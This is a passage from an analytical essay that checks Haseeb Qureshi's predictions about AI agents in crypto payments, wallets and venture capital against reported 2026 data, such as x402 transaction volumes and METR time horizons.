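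This also explains why he could say in a single interview both that AI was spreading more slowly than anyone had expected and that behavior would change fast. By his rough count, only 12% of people had ever used an AI product, and about 1% of those had paid for one. Roberts (2026), in *The API economy may soon grow by tens of millions of customers*, reports Qureshi's view in late March that shopping by agents would be huge but would take years to spread from tinkerers to early adopters. Roberts thought it would come sooner. The essay makes the longest-range prediction, that in ten years, or about 2036, people will be amazed that anyone had to use crypto directly.

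He based part of this on METR's time horizons, citing 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. He described the measure as how long an agent can work unattended, but it is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The agent may finish much sooner. That success rate is far below the reliability he demands for handling money, so a long time horizon doesn't mean an agent is ready to manage savings.

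In December 2025, Qureshi predicted that wallet automation would remain "minimal" in 2026 and that agents would not be paying each other or spending meaningful money. The payment forecast was holding up well in summer 2026. The Big Whale's *Future of Finance* (2026), which covers a July 29 event, reports that the vast majority of agent transactions were experimental. Payments through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services, came to about $30,000 a day, or roughly $11 million a year.

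Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the blockchain NEAR, disputed this as a guest on *The Chopping Block*. He said that commerce between agents was already live, and cited $240 million of volume in one day. That is 8,000 times the x402 figure, but the two figures probably measure different things. Volume on a blockchain can include people exchanging one token for another, and it doesn't show how much agents spent on goods or services. Another guest, Mert Mumtaz, remained skeptical.

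The wallet forecast is harder to score because companies released many tools, but the launches don't show how many people have handed their wallets to agents. According to PYMNTS, Trust Wallet launched a kit that lets agents trade and transfer funds autonomously, and OwlTing introduced a wallet for AI assistants. Roberts reports that PayPal, Coinbase and others backed a shared wallet standard for agents. These launches show that companies expect demand, though the small x402 payments suggest that few agents were doing much shopping.

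Agents may also turn out not to need crypto. The Big Whale concludes that they don't need stablecoins, tokens that hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. In CoinDesk's *Bitwise CEO says AI Is 'Unstoppable freight train' for Crypto* (2026), Diogo Monica of the venture firm Haun Ventures also doubts that agents need new blockchain payment systems. If so, agents could use ordinary bank accounts and cards and still take over much of the checking and choosing that Qureshi describes.

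### Venture capital and his own job

Qureshi has said more about the daily work of venture capital than about any other occupation outside programming. In *How to Build a VC Firm*, he divides that work into finding deals, selecting them, winning them and supporting the founders afterward. He advises firms to use AI to record and analyze their pitch meetings, and says AI makes it much easier to study great investors of the past. That mostly helps with selection, which he calls "a pretty small part of the overall game."

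Winning deals matters most, in his view, because the best founders can take money from any investor. They choose one for its reputation and connections, and he calls venture "a people business." This suggests that a partner's job is fairly safe from agents. An analyst who mainly researches companies is more exposed, although Qureshi does not say so. He urges firms to hire people who are better than the partners. His firm, Dragonfly, had about 45 staff when he wrote this.

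This conclusion about managing partners is convenient for Qureshi, who is one. He may since have become less sure of it, because in August he was thinking about his own job, among other things. Part of Yudasina's long interview with him covers why he chose crypto over AI and why he finds venture capital "kind of cringe," but its listed topics don't include AI's effect on jobs.

On Bankless, he described a different threat to his work. He said agents may become a massive part of crypto but there may be "not necessarily that much to invest into," because agents can use the same blockchains and services that people already use. An investor in new companies could therefore predict the growth of agents correctly and still find few companies to invest in.
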